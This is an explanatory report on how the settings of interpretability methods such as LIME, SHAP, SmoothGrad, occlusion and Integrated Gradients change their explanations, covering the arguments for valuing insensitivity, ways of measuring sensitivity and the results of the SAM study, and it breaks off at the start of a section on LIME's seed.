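# Hyperparameter sensitivity of interpretability methods

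## What the settings of an explanation method are

A machine-learning model, such as an image classifier, computes its output from millions of learned numbers called weights. Nobody can tell from the weights alone why an input led to a particular output, so researchers use interpretability methods to find out. Many of these methods score each part of the input (a pixel, a word, a column of a table) by how much it contributed to the output. Others search the network for the components that produce a behaviour, or search the training data for the examples that influenced a prediction.

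Nearly all explanation methods have settings, such as a number of samples, a noise level, a reference input or a random seed. Two people who choose different values for these settings can get different explanations of the same prediction. The hyperparameter sensitivity of a method is how much its explanation changes when a setting changes while the model and the input stay the same. In machine learning, a hyperparameter is a quantity that people fix rather than learn from data. The word most often refers to choices about training a model, such as the learning rate, but here it refers to the settings of the explanation method.

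A compact notation helps. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, a study of methods that explain image classifiers, write an explanation as

a = A(f, x, H)

where f is the model, reduced to a single output such as the probability of one class, x is the input, H is the set of settings, and A is the explanation method. The result a is an attribution: one score per input feature. For an image it is an attribution map, which people usually view as a heatmap laid over the picture. The supplement to *SAM* adds that H can be empty for some methods.

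A has three inputs, and changing any of them can change the result. To test the effect of x, one can add faint noise to a photograph and check whether the explanation changes. Such tests are hard to interpret because the model may also respond to the noise. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking Robustness* that the current notion of robustness largely ignores the difference in the model's outputs. They want a measure that exposes weaknesses of the attribution method rather than of the network.

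One can also change f, in which case a good explanation should change too. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a classifier's trained weights with random ones and found that guided backpropagation still produced visually similar maps. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that a method that behaves this way cannot by itself support strong claims about how a particular model reasons.

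Finally, one can change only H, which is the subject of this report. The model and the input stay the same, so any difference between the two explanations comes from the method. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) lists sensitivity to H as a separate property from sensitivity to the input. The two are not completely separate, since the same paper notes that the choice of reference input also affects how strongly an explanation reacts to changes in x.

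### Six attribution methods and their settings

The plain gradient is the simplest attribution method. It is the derivative of the model's output with respect to each input feature, ∂f/∂xᵢ, and it measures how much a tiny change in that feature would change the output. It has no settings, but gradient maps of image classifiers look noisy, and a gradient can be close to zero for a feature that matters a great deal. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Its output rises by about 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but its gradient at x = 1 is only about 0.034 because the curve has flattened. Several of the other methods exist largely to fix these defects, and many of the settings come from those fixes.

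Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced for image networks, needs no gradients. The method slides a square patch across the image and records how far the model's output falls at each position. The user must choose the patch's size, its stride (how many pixels it moves at a time) and its fill, typically grey or black.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. For an image, LIME first divides the picture into superpixels, contiguous patches of similar pixels. It then makes many copies of the picture with random superpixels greyed out, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results, whose coefficients are the attribution. The fit weights each copy by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ is the kernel width, so closer copies count for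 more. The settings are the number of copies, the kernel width, the method of dividing the image, the number of superpixels the final explanation may use, and the random seed for choosing which superpixels to grey out.

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It uses the Shapley value from game theory. Features are added to the input one at a time, in random order, and each feature's score is the average change in output when it is added. An exact calculation needs 2^d evaluations for d features, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible above about twenty features, so general-purpose versions use a sample. Features that have not yet been added still need values, which SHAP commonly takes from a set of examples called the background data. The settings are therefore the number of samples, the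 background data, the rule for filling in absent features, and again a seed.

*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) introduces a method of the same name for reducing noise in gradient maps. The method makes n copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, computes the gradient for every copy and averages the results. The paper names n and σ as hyperparameters and also discusses other options, such as whether to show absolute values and where to cap extreme ones. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues warn that a map may come out almost entirely black without a cap. These options affect what a reader sees as much as n and σ do, but published lists of settings tend to leave them out.

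Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, deals with the flattening problem. The user supplies a baseline x′, a reference input such as an all-black image, and the method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

On the curve above, with baseline 0, this gives 0.993, the full rise in the output. In general, the scores of all features add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. The settings are the baseline and the number of steps used to approximate the integral. The path could also count as a setting, since variants of the method replace the straight line with another path.

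Methods that examine a network's internals also have settings. Circuit discovery searches for a small part of a network that carries out a given behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) documents that it depends partly on how the researcher replaces internal activations and combines scores across examples. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its settings include the dictionary size, the target level of sparsity and the random seed. Training-data attribution scores training examples by their influence on a model's behaviour. Its hyperparameters include regularisation strength, projection dimension and the training epoch, according to *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025).

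### Precision, defining and arbitrary settings

All of these are called hyperparameters, but they do quite different jobs. They can be sorted by how changing each one affects the computed quantity. The labels below are for convenience and are not standard terms in the literature.

A precision setting, such as the number of steps in Integrated Gradients, only controls how closely the method approximates a fixed quantity. A defining setting, such as the baseline, changes which quantity the method computes. An arbitrary setting, such as the random seed, has no value that is better justified than any other. The baseline is not arbitrary in this sense, since one can argue for a grey baseline over a black one.

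| Method | Precision settings | Defining settings | Arbitrary settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | none | none | none |
| Occlusion | stride | patch size, filler | none |
| LIME | number of samples | superpixels, kernel width, length of explanation | seed |
| SHAP (sampled) | number of samples | background data, rule for absent features | seed |
| SmoothGrad | number of noisy copies | noise width σ | seed |
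| Integrated Gradients | number of steps | baseline, path | none, if the baseline is fixed |

Sarpong and Commey's toy model illustrates the difference between precision and definition. The model multiplies its two inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, and the task is to explain its output of 1 at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each input a score of exactly 1/2. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over K steps, and if it takes the gradient at the far end of each step, it gets (K + 1)/(2K) instead. That is 0.525 for 20 steps and about 0.502 for 300, the two ends of the range that the survey describes as typical. The score approaches 1/2 as the number of steps increases.

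Moving the baseline to (1, 0) changes the scores to 0 for the first input and 1 for the second, because only the second input changes between the baseline and (1, 1). Using more steps won't remove the difference between these scores and the earlier ones. Neither result is a mistake. A baseline of (0, 0) suits someone who wants to know how the output arises when both inputs start at zero, which splits the credit evenly, while a baseline of (1, 0) suits someone who takes the first input as given.

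If an explanation changes when a precision setting changes, the user has used too little computation and can fix this by raising the setting until the explanation stops changing. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a procedure of this sort from Graziani and colleagues, in which the user adjusts the hyperparameters step by step and looks for the point at which the explanations converge. Integrated Gradients also has a check that requires no second run. The scores should sum to f(x) − f(x′), which is 1 in the toy example. With 20 steps they sum to 1.05, so the approximation is slightly off.

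The same check cannot help in choosing a baseline, because (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1) both sum to exactly what they should, each relative to its own baseline. Raising a defining setting does not help either, because the answers need not converge. SmoothGrad's noise width, σ, is an example. On the curve 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, the average over infinitely many noisy copies is about 0.038 when σ is 0.1 and about 0.77 when σ is 0.5, a twentyfold difference that is not due to sampling error.

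*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) supports a more general argument for treating such settings as part of the question. It shows that eight popular methods, including all six above, amount to fitting a linear model to f in some neighbourhood of the input, and differ only in the neighbourhood and the measure of misfit. SmoothGrad becomes the plain gradient as its noise width shrinks to zero, so changing a setting can amount to changing the method. The paper also proves a "no free lunch" theorem. For any linear explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its worst error is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any linear model could achieve over the whole input space. Asking for the best explanation, or the best kernel width, therefore makes sense only once someone has specified the neighbourhood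 of interest.

Sarpong and Commey consider dependence on the baseline "the correct behaviour", and a fault only when researchers fail to state their baseline or when they present the attribution as canonical. That seems right, but disclosing a defining setting does not tell users which value to pick. People can tune a predictive model by trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data with known answers, but explanations have no known answers to check against. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) concludes that automatic tuning is not possible, since no single metric measures how good an explanation is overall.

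### Two behaviours of a random seed

The random seed can sometimes be ignored. When a method estimates a fixed quantity by sampling, the seed determines which samples it draws, and the seed's influence shrinks as the number of samples grows. For SHAP values estimated from random orderings of the features, the variance is proportional to 1/M for M orderings, so four times as many orderings halve the typical error. The seed's effect therefore depends on the precision setting, in this case the number of orderings, and it may still be a problem when limited compute keeps that number small.

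Other methods search for an explanation instead of estimating one by averaging. Meaningful Perturbation, by Fong and Vedaldi, searches for a small mask such that blurring the image under it drives the class score towards zero. It starts from an initial mask and improves it by gradient descent. Many masks may work about equally well, and the starting point can determine which one the search finds. Running the search for longer brings each run closer to its own solution, but does not necessarily bring two runs closer to each other. Fong and Vedaldi avoided the issue by starting from a fixed circular mask. This hides the dependence on the starting point without removing it, and Bansal and colleagues point out that it strongly biases the search towards a certain type of explanation.

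Increasing the number of search steps may not make the result more precise. In one example from the supplement to *SAM*, a standard ResNet-50 classifier's mask for a picture of a couch looked stable after 209 steps, noisy after 289, stable after 379 and noisy again after 449. For a version of the network trained to withstand small pixel changes, the search settled within about ten steps, and masks from different seeds largely agreed across the full set of images. The seed's effect on the final mask therefore depends on the model as well as the method.

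A user who does not know which situation applies can find out by repeating the explanation with several seeds at increasing budgets. If the results converge, the disagreement was sampling noise, and more computation will remove it. If they stay different, the user could average them, but the average over random starting points is a new quantity that may not be a good solution to the original search. Its value also depends on how the user draws the starting points, so that choice becomes one of the settings that define the explanation.

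## Why insensitivity to settings is counted as a mark of trustworthiness

Researchers usually report it as a defect when an explanation changes with its seed or noise width. Bansal and colleagues give three reasons: sensitivity to arbitrary choices makes results harder to reproduce, casts doubt on whether the explanation is correct, and weakens users' trust. A fourth reason, also familiar in statistics, is that a user with many settings to choose from can keep trying them until the explanation looks right. These reasons are independent of each other, and they do not all support the same conclusion.

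### Reproducing a result

According to the argument from reproducibility, a basic requirement of research is that other people can reproduce a published result, and they cannot if it depends on an unreported setting. Bansal and colleagues draw a parallel with reinforcement learning, where methods are notoriously sensitive to their hyperparameters, and see this kind of sensitivity as a major cause of machine learning's replication crisis.

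Both premises are sound, but they support a conclusion about reporting, not about the methods themselves. An occlusion map depends on the patch size, but anyone who knows the patch size, stride and fill can reproduce it exactly. A LIME explanation can also be reproduced if its author publishes the seed with the other settings. Omitting a setting does more harm when a method is sensitive to it, but the omission is still what prevents others from reproducing the result.

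Full reporting is difficult, though, because some settings are buried in the code. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) describes a case in LIME's code for tabular data. The program sorts each column's values into bins, such as ages 30 to 40, and samples among the bins. It then turns each sampled bin back into a number the model can use by drawing a random value from inside the bin. Someone who knows LIME only from its published formula would not think to report this extra draw, though the omission would be harmless if the method were insensitive to such settings.

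Exact repetition is also an easy standard to meet. If an explanation appears only with seed 7, anyone can reproduce it by using that seed, but it still reveals very little about the model.

### Contradictory answers to one question

The argument from correctness explains what is wrong with the seed-7 result. It has three premises:

1. The question has one correct answer.
2. Two settings each yield an answer to that question, and the answers contradict each other.
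3. Neither setting is better justified than the other.

The first two premises imply that at least one answer is wrong, and the third implies that the user cannot tell which. The probabilities of two contradictory answers add up to at most 1, so a user with no reason to prefer either can give each a probability of at most 1/2. If ten seeds produce ten mutually incompatible answers, the maximum for each is 1/10.

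Suppose LIME is used to explain why a model refused a loan, and it ranks income as the most important feature with one random seed and age with another. With the kernel width and other defining settings fixed, LIME's linear fit approaches a single result as the number of samples grows, so at most one of the two rankings can match that result. A user who reports either ranking without checking may be reporting sampling noise.

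The argument is valid, so any dispute must be about its premises. The second premise is true less often than it seems, because different scores need not contradict each other. For example, scores of 0.30 and 0.33 for the same feature are compatible if each has a sampling error of 0.05.

A search method can also return different answers that are all correct. If Meaningful Perturbation finds different masks from two seeds and both drive the class score towards zero, both are correct, because each is a region of the kind the user asked for. The masks contradict each other only if a reader takes a mask to mark *the* pixels on which the model relies. In that case, the disagreement is evidence against the reader's interpretation, and the method may have worked as intended.

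### Picking the answer

A published explanation is weak evidence about the model if several acceptable settings give different explanations, the user sees these explanations before choosing one, and readers never learn about the others.

If an explanation changes with the random seed, an analyst can try several seeds and publish the result they prefer. Suppose a company wants to show that its model judged an applicant on income, and the explanation method ranks income first in one run out of five, depending on the seed. An analyst who tries ten seeds has a chance of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, of finding at least one such ranking to publish. Readers learn almost nothing from that ranking, because the analyst could nearly always have produced one. Publishing the seed lets readers reproduce the ranking, but they still need to see the other nine runs.

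Even an honest analyst can unintentionally select for plausibility, for example by adjusting a noise width until the map outlines the dog in the image and then stopping. *Unifying VXAI* warns that developers who judge explanations by eye are prone to confirmation bias, and that an explanation people find plausible is not necessarily faithful.

Committing to all settings beforehand stops an analyst from picking the answer, however sensitive the method is, but it doesn't show readers whether other reasonable settings would have given a different answer. Using widely used defaults doesn't show this either, and whoever set a default may have chosen it because its maps looked good.

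Insensitivity to settings also doesn't limit the analyst's choice of method, which is a larger freedom than the choice of settings. An analyst can run five methods that are all insensitive to their settings and publish only the most convenient explanation. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that practitioners often use several explanation methods and can get conflicting results, and that there was little research on how they resolve the conflict.

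### Users' trust

The argument from trust is psychological. Users will trust an explanation less if they see it change for no visible reason, and an explanation nobody trusts is useless, so methods should be insensitive to their settings.

The claim about users is mostly asserted. Bansal and colleagues mention a doctor's trust in a model's explanation, but support the point with citations instead of an experiment. DFKI, the German research centre behind the VXAI review, makes the same claim in its online catalogue of metrics and cites only Bansal and colleagues. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) describes a hypothetical self-driving car whose passengers receive completely different explanations within a few seconds, and predicts that they "will get confused and lose trust". In that scenario, however, the input also changes, though only slightly. No published study seems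 to have tested the claim directly by showing people one prediction explained under two settings and measuring their trust.

The closest experiments study how people respond to explanations, rather than to changes in a method's settings. In a pre-registered experiment (one whose design the researchers fixed in advance), *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, including wrong ones, but that inconsistencies within an explanation could reduce this overreliance. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) described treating logical fallacies in an explanation as cues to the system's reliability. People do react to contradictions they can see, but someone looking at a single attribution map, computed at a single setting, will notice the method's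 sensitivity only by running it again with different settings.

These results also cast doubt on the assumption that a loss of trust is bad. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2024), in *Dissenting Explanations*, gave people conflicting predictions, each with an explanation, as they tried to identify deceptive reviews. This reduced their overreliance on the model's predictions without lowering overall accuracy. The conflict came from different models, so the result does not transfer directly to hyperparameter settings, but it suggests that showing people a disagreement can be more useful than hiding it.

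How much people trust an explanation is a poor guide to whether it deserves trust. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani with 41 participants. The participants were 9.8 times more likely to trust a model when it came with a misleading explanation than when it came with none, although the model made the same wrong decisions in both cases. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found in a study of 327 people that the system's accuracy mattered most for trust. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, found that only about half of the papers comparing explanations with no explanation or a random one confirmed that explanations raise trust.

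The argument's one good point is that an unstable explanation could drive users away from a sound model. *Unifying VXAI* notes that when a map looks odd, people cannot reliably tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault. But trust cannot be all that matters, because a developer could secure it by fixing the seed and never showing a second map.

### A method that never changes its answer

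A method can satisfy all four arguments and still be useless. If a method returned a bright disc in the centre of the picture for every image and every model, anyone could reproduce its maps, no two settings would produce conflicting maps, analysts would have nothing to pick, and users would never see the explanation change. However, its output would contain no information about the model.

A method that always highlights the centre of the image might look respectable, because most photographs have their subject near the middle. *Unifying VXAI* lists this approach among the trivial methods that can do well when researchers score maps against regions marked by people.

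The usual reply is that nobody considers insensitivity sufficient. Bansal and colleagues, for example, require it of an explanation "aside from being faithful". That answers the extreme case, but milder ones occur in practice. A designer can make a method more stable by smoothing its output, which may remove differences that came from the model. Bansal and colleagues found that the more noisy copies SmoothGrad averaged, the more its maps for an ordinary classifier resembled the plain gradient maps of a differently trained one, and they warn that this could mislead users. Some of the resemblance may be genuine, since both networks classified the test images correctly and noise can make similar maps look different. Stability across settings cannot establish which explanation is right, because that requires changing the model and checking that the explanation changes too.

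### One question or several

The other main objection concerns defining settings, which select the question a method answers. Two values of such a setting can give different answers that are both correct, as the two baselines did in the toy model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, so a method that suppressed this variation would be worse.

Some work in the philosophy of science supports this objection. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) defends a pluralist view on which one phenomenon can have several acceptable explanations, and which one is preferable depends on the context. Its example is a rainbow, which can be explained in two compatible ways, by deducing it from the laws of optics and the state of the atmosphere or by tracing the sunlight as it enters the raindrops and bends.

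This objection needs a limit, because a defender of any unstable method could claim that each value of each setting corresponds to a different question. The defence is legitimate only if the user can say, before seeing the answers, what the two questions are and why one of them is of interest. "How does the output arise when both inputs start at zero?" passes this test. But few people could explain why they want the gradient averaged at a noise width of 0.15 rather than 0.14. For them, the two widths are two ways of answering the same vaguer question, so a disagreement between the results is a reason to doubt the answer.

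**A conclusion drawn from an explanation should hold across all settings that are equally justified for the question it answers.** This narrower requirement is what remains of the demand for insensitivity. Let Q be the question and J(Q) the set of settings equally justified for it. A conclusion C passes if it is true of A(f, x, H) for every H in J(Q).

The requirement applies to conclusions, so the scores may change. In the toy model with baseline (0, 0), the scores change slightly with the number of steps, but the conclusion that both inputs contribute equally still holds. If the question leaves open whether the baseline should be (0, 0) or (1, 0), that conclusion fails, and the scores support only the weaker conclusion that the second input contributes at least half. If (0, 1) is equally acceptable, even this conclusion fails, because the second input scores 0 with that baseline.

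Which values belong in J(Q) depends on the kind of setting. Larger samples are better justified than smaller ones, so results from too small a sample do not count against a conclusion. All seeds are equally justified, so a conclusion must hold for nearly all of them, but not every one, because enough draws will eventually include an unrepresentative sample. For a defining setting, J(Q) contains whatever range the question leaves open.

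The requirement is weakest in this last case, because no formula determines which values are equally justified. An analyst who dislikes a result can shrink the range until the result drops out, and so can still pick the answer. Stating the range before running the method limits this problem, just as committing to a single setting does, and also shows readers how much variation the analyst was willing to test.

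### Where evaluation frameworks place the property

*Unifying VXAI* sorts the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups and relates them to seven desirable properties of explanations. It places the hyperparameter sensitivity group under Consistency, the requirement that a method give the same explanation when repeated on the same input and model. That group has six sources, compared with 119 for tests against data with known or human-marked answers. The review calls Fidelity, its term for faithfulness, the most critical property for trustworthiness, a ranking that fits the case of the bright disc.

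Insensitivity to settings fits Consistency less well. Occlusion involves no randomness, so repeating it always gives the same map. This makes it perfectly consistent by the review's definition, even though the map depends on the patch size. The definition suits random seeds better than settings that determine what the method measures. A poor score on this metric may reflect noise in the method, or may only show that the tester changed what was being measured. Similarly, *Unifying VXAI* does not require two models to receive the same explanation, because they may reach the same prediction by different reasoning.

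Other frameworks cover settings in less depth. *Explainability Fact Sheets* mentions LIME's dependence on its random sample under the heading "Explanation Invariance". *What Makes a Good Explanation?* has four main groups of properties: robustness, fidelity, compactness and homogeneity. Robustness there concerns changes to the input.

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose four axioms for a reliable explanation:

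- It should change little when the input changes slightly.
- It should treat two features that carry the same information, such as height in inches and in centimetres, consistently.
- It should change smoothly as the model goes through small updates.
- It should withstand small shifts in the distribution of the data.

None of the four axioms covers the settings of the explanation method. They cover tests that alter the input, the structure of the features, the model's parameters, or the process that generates the data. Sampling noise enters only indirectly, when Sengupta and colleagues say that it makes LIME violate the first axiom. A method that uses a fresh seed on each run will give different explanations for the same input, so a test that varies only the input would mix the effect of the seed with the effect of the input.

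Their score is 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average difference between the explanation before and after a small change. It could be extended to settings by applying the change to H, but the bright disc has Δ = 0 under any change, so it would score a perfect 1. A related problem appears in their results, where mutual information, a measure of statistical association, came out as more reliable than gradient-based and Shapley-based methods, even though Sengupta and colleagues call it a non-explanatory baseline because it does not produce attributions for individual inputs. They intend the score to complement tests of faithfulness, and it is not enough without them.

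Schuster and Boge build the missing half into their criterion, which they call explanatory robustness. Take two explanation methods, X and X̂, with the same goal, and convert their outputs to a common format. For models f and f′, the criterion requires

d(X(f), X̂(f)) < ε, and d(X(f), X̂(f′)) > ε′ whenever f and f′ differ by more than a set amount,

where d measures the difference between two explanations and the context fixes the tolerances. There is a parallel pair of conditions for individual predictions. The bright disc meets the first condition and fails the second. Because different cases can sometimes deserve the same explanation, Schuster and Boge also give a weaker version in which such agreement only has to be rare. As a prior requirement, each method must by itself give similar explanations for similar cases and different ones for different cases.

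The criterion does not mention settings, but it can be applied to them by treating a method at two settings as two methods. The first condition then requires the results at both settings to agree, and the restriction to methods with the same goal exempts settings that change the question the method answers. But agreement between settings is weaker evidence than agreement between methods. Schuster and Boge base their case on the biologist Richard Levins's idea that truth lies where independent lies intersect. SHAP and LIME are prone to different errors, so their agreement is less likely to come from a shared error. Two runs of LIME at different settings share most of their weaknesses and may agree because they are wrong in the same way.

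Even agreement between methods has unproven value. Schuster and Boge describe their study as purely conceptual, and the experiments they cite show only that violating the criteria makes an explanation less credible. They leave it to benchmarks in which researchers know the right explanation in advance to test whether explanations that meet the criteria are more often correct.

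## How sensitivity is measured, and the first systematic study

A researcher who wants to measure hyperparameter sensitivity keeps the model and the input fixed, chooses one setting, and runs the explanation method at several values of it while the other settings stay at their defaults. One of the resulting explanations, usually the one at the default value, serves as the reference, and the researcher compares the others with it. For a reference value h₀, alternatives h₁, …, hₖ and a similarity measure s, the result for an input x is

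S(x) = (1/k) · Σⱼ s(A(f, x, h₀), A(f, x, hⱼ))

Averaging S(x) over many inputs gives one score for that method and setting, and a low score means high sensitivity. Bansal and colleagues used this procedure in *SAM*, which they call the first systematic study of how hyperparameters affect explanations.

The choice of reference can greatly change the measured sensitivity. Suppose a method averages independent random samples, as SmoothGrad does. The expected squared difference between a map made from n samples and another made from m samples is proportional to 1/n + 1/m. If the reference uses 50 samples and the alternative 800, the sum is about 0.021, and 94% of it comes from noise in the reference. If the reference uses 800 samples and the alternative 500, the sum is about 0.003. The same method therefore looks more than six times as steady in the second test.

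### Similarity measures and how they disagree

The result also depends on the similarity measure. Suppose that two settings give these attributions for the same five features:

a = (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.06, 0.04)
b = (0.3, 0.5, 0.04, 0.1, 0.06)

The Spearman correlation compares the two rankings. For n features, it is 1 − 6Σdᵢ²/(n(n² − 1)), where dᵢ is the difference between feature i's two ranks. It equals 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The features rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in a and 2, 1, 5, 3, 4 in b, so the squared differences add up to 8 and the correlation is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6.

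A user who reads only the top of the list may prefer the Jaccard index, which is the size of two sets' overlap divided by the size of their union.

| Measure | Value for a and b |
|---|---|
| Spearman correlation of the ranks | 0.6 |
| Pearson (linear) correlation of the scores | 0.72 |
| Jaccard index of the top feature | 0 |
| Jaccard index of the top two features | 1 |
| Jaccard index of the top three features | 0.5 |

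So the two settings agree on which two features are most important but disagree on which of them ranks first. Both the score of 0 for the top feature and the perfect score for the top two are accurate, but the 0 is the relevant figure if a bank has to tell an applicant the main reason for a refusal.

Spearman correlation gives every rank the same weight. In the example, the last three features carry only a fifth of the total attribution but account for 6 of the 8 units of squared difference. The problem is larger for images. A 224 × 224 pixel image has 50,176 ranks, and most of them may belong to background pixels with scores near zero, whose order is largely noise.

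Images also have a spatial layout, which rank correlation ignores. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two maps within small windows and averages the results. For one window it is

SSIM = [(2μₐμ_b + c₁)(2σₐ_b + c₂)] / [(μₐ² + μ_b² + c₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + c₂)]

where the μ's are the mean values of the two maps in the window, σₐ² and σ_b² are their variances, σₐ_b is their covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical maps score 1. Two windows in which both maps are blank also score 1, so SSIM can rate a method as steady because its maps are mostly empty.

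Bansal and colleagues compared maps using SSIM, Spearman correlation and the Pearson correlation between the maps' histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). HOG divides a picture into cells and records the directions of the edges in each, so the third measure responds more to outlines than to the strength of the scores. Before comparing the maps, Bansal and colleagues divided most of them by each map's largest absolute value. This does not change the pixels' ranks, but one extreme pixel can rescale a whole map and so change its SSIM.

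### The spread of a score

The other approach measures how much an explanation's quality score changes. *Unifying VXAI* attributes this idea to Chen and colleagues, who compared the stability of scores such as fidelity across settings. The review lists 11 sources in a separate group for tests that repeat a method on the same input and model without changing its configuration. A test of random seeds fits either group, so the six sources listed under hyperparameter sensitivity understate how often researchers have tested seeds.

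Bansal and colleagues used three scores. The deletion score sets pixels to zero in order of attribution, highest first, and tracks the probability of the class. If the attribution map is right, the probability should fall quickly, so a low score is good. The insertion score starts from an empty image and adds pixels in the same order, so a high score is good. The localization error measures how badly the map locates the hand-outlined main object. The spread is the standard deviation of a score across hyperparameter settings.

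Two quite different maps can have the same score, so this approach can miss changes that a reader would notice. It can also show a large change between nearly identical maps, as in the one-pixel test below.

The result of either approach depends on the range of settings tried. For small changes, the standard deviation of a score is roughly its slope with respect to the setting times the standard deviation of the values tried, so doubling the range roughly doubles the measured sensitivity. Bansal and colleagues tested occlusion, which they call Sliding Patch, over two ranges of patch size. For the ordinary GoogLeNet, the standard deviation of a single explanation's insertion score averaged 0.021 over sizes of 52, 53 and 54 pixels and 0.135 over sizes from 5 to 53, so someone who reported only the first figure could call the method stable.

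Comparisons between settings have the same problem. A tester can vary the number of optimisation steps from 10 to 450, or only from 290 to 310, whereas seeds 0 to 4 are five random draws with no range to widen. Whether the number of steps matters more than the seed therefore depends on the range of steps the tester chose. Taking the range from published work, as Bansal and colleagues did for the wide range of patch sizes, at least ties the result to values that people use.

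### The design of the SAM study

The study covers seven methods: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Sliding Patch, LIME and Meaningful Perturbation. The first two have no settings, and Integrated Gradients appears mainly in a comparison between networks, so the sensitivity findings concern the other four.

Bansal and colleagues applied them to two image classifiers, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and to an adversarially trained version of each. In adversarial training, an algorithm searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the network's error, and the network learns from the altered image. These "robust" networks withstand such changes better but are less accurate. On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, GoogLeNet's accuracy fell from 68.9% to 50.9% and ResNet-50's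 from 75.6% to 56.3%. They tested the methods on 1,735 of these images, drawn at random from those that all four networks classified correctly, and published their code and the list of images.

The table gives the average SSIM between the reference map and the maps at other values. The last column gives the SSIM for the image on which ordinary ResNet-50's maps agreed least.

| Setting (reference; alternatives) | GoogLeNet | Robust GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 | Worst image, ResNet-50 |
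|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad copies (50; 100 to 800) | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| Patch size, narrow (53; 52 and 54) | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Patch size, wide (29; 5 to 53) | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| LIME seed (0; 1 to 4) | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Meaningful Perturbation seed (0; 1 to 4) | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

Averaged over the four networks, a new seed changed LIME's maps (mean SSIM 0.63) more than a large change in patch size changed Sliding Patch's (0.70). The comparison across methods is rough because Sliding Patch often produces blank areas, which raise SSIM.

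SmoothGrad's number of copies is a precision setting. SmoothGrad's low figures for the ordinary networks come partly from the noisy 50-copy reference. For the ResNet-50 image in the last column, the maps at 50 and 800 copies look alike, but the sum of their pixel differences is more than five times the robust network's. SmoothGrad's maps also changed with the noise width, which is a defining setting.

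### Patch size and the size of the object

Bansal and colleagues tested how the patch size in Sliding Patch interacts with object size. They made two artificial images of 224 × 224 pixels, each with a tennis ball on an empty background. The ball was 19 pixels wide in one and 84 in the other. They ran the method with patches 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels wide.

For the small ball, the highlighted region grew with the patch until it was much larger than the ball, because a larger patch can touch the ball from farther away. If the patch has the same colour as the background, it changes the picture only when it touches the ball. Its centre can then lie anywhere in a square of side s + p − 1, where s is the width of the ball and p the width of the patch. For the 19-pixel ball, the side is 23 pixels with the smallest patch and 71 with the largest. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution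 Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves the related result that, in a version of the method that divides the image into fixed patches, a pixel can receive credit for an effect in which it plays no part.

The maps for the large ball were blank with patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels. Sarpong and Commey point out that occlusion measures only what a patch adds to the rest of the image and ignores all other combinations of features. When several parts of an object are each enough for recognition, removing any one of them changes little. For example, if f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂), setting either input to zero at the point (1, 1) leaves the output at 1, so both inputs score zero. One of the real photographs, of a white fence, gave almost no attribution even with a 53-pixel patch.

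Bansal and colleagues conclude that the method is prone to error because users do not know the size of the object in advance. That is fair if the user wants to know where the evidence is, but a blank map is still a correct answer to the narrower question of whether the prediction depends on any single small square. A user would be wrong to conclude from it that nothing in the picture matters.

That defence does not apply to the narrow test, where the patch sizes differ by a single pixel. The maps barely changed, with an average SSIM of at least 0.92, but the localization error changed much more. Its standard deviation is about 10% of the mean according to the main text, but about a quarter of the mean in the supplement's figures for the ordinary networks (0.093 against a mean of 0.352, and 0.118 against 0.465). The "10%" seems to refer to percentage points. The error probably changed more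 than the maps because localization tests usually draw a box around the strongest part of the map and count it as right or wrong depending on its overlap with the true box. A slight change in the map can therefore change the result from right to wrong, or the reverse.

### LIME's seed and superpixels

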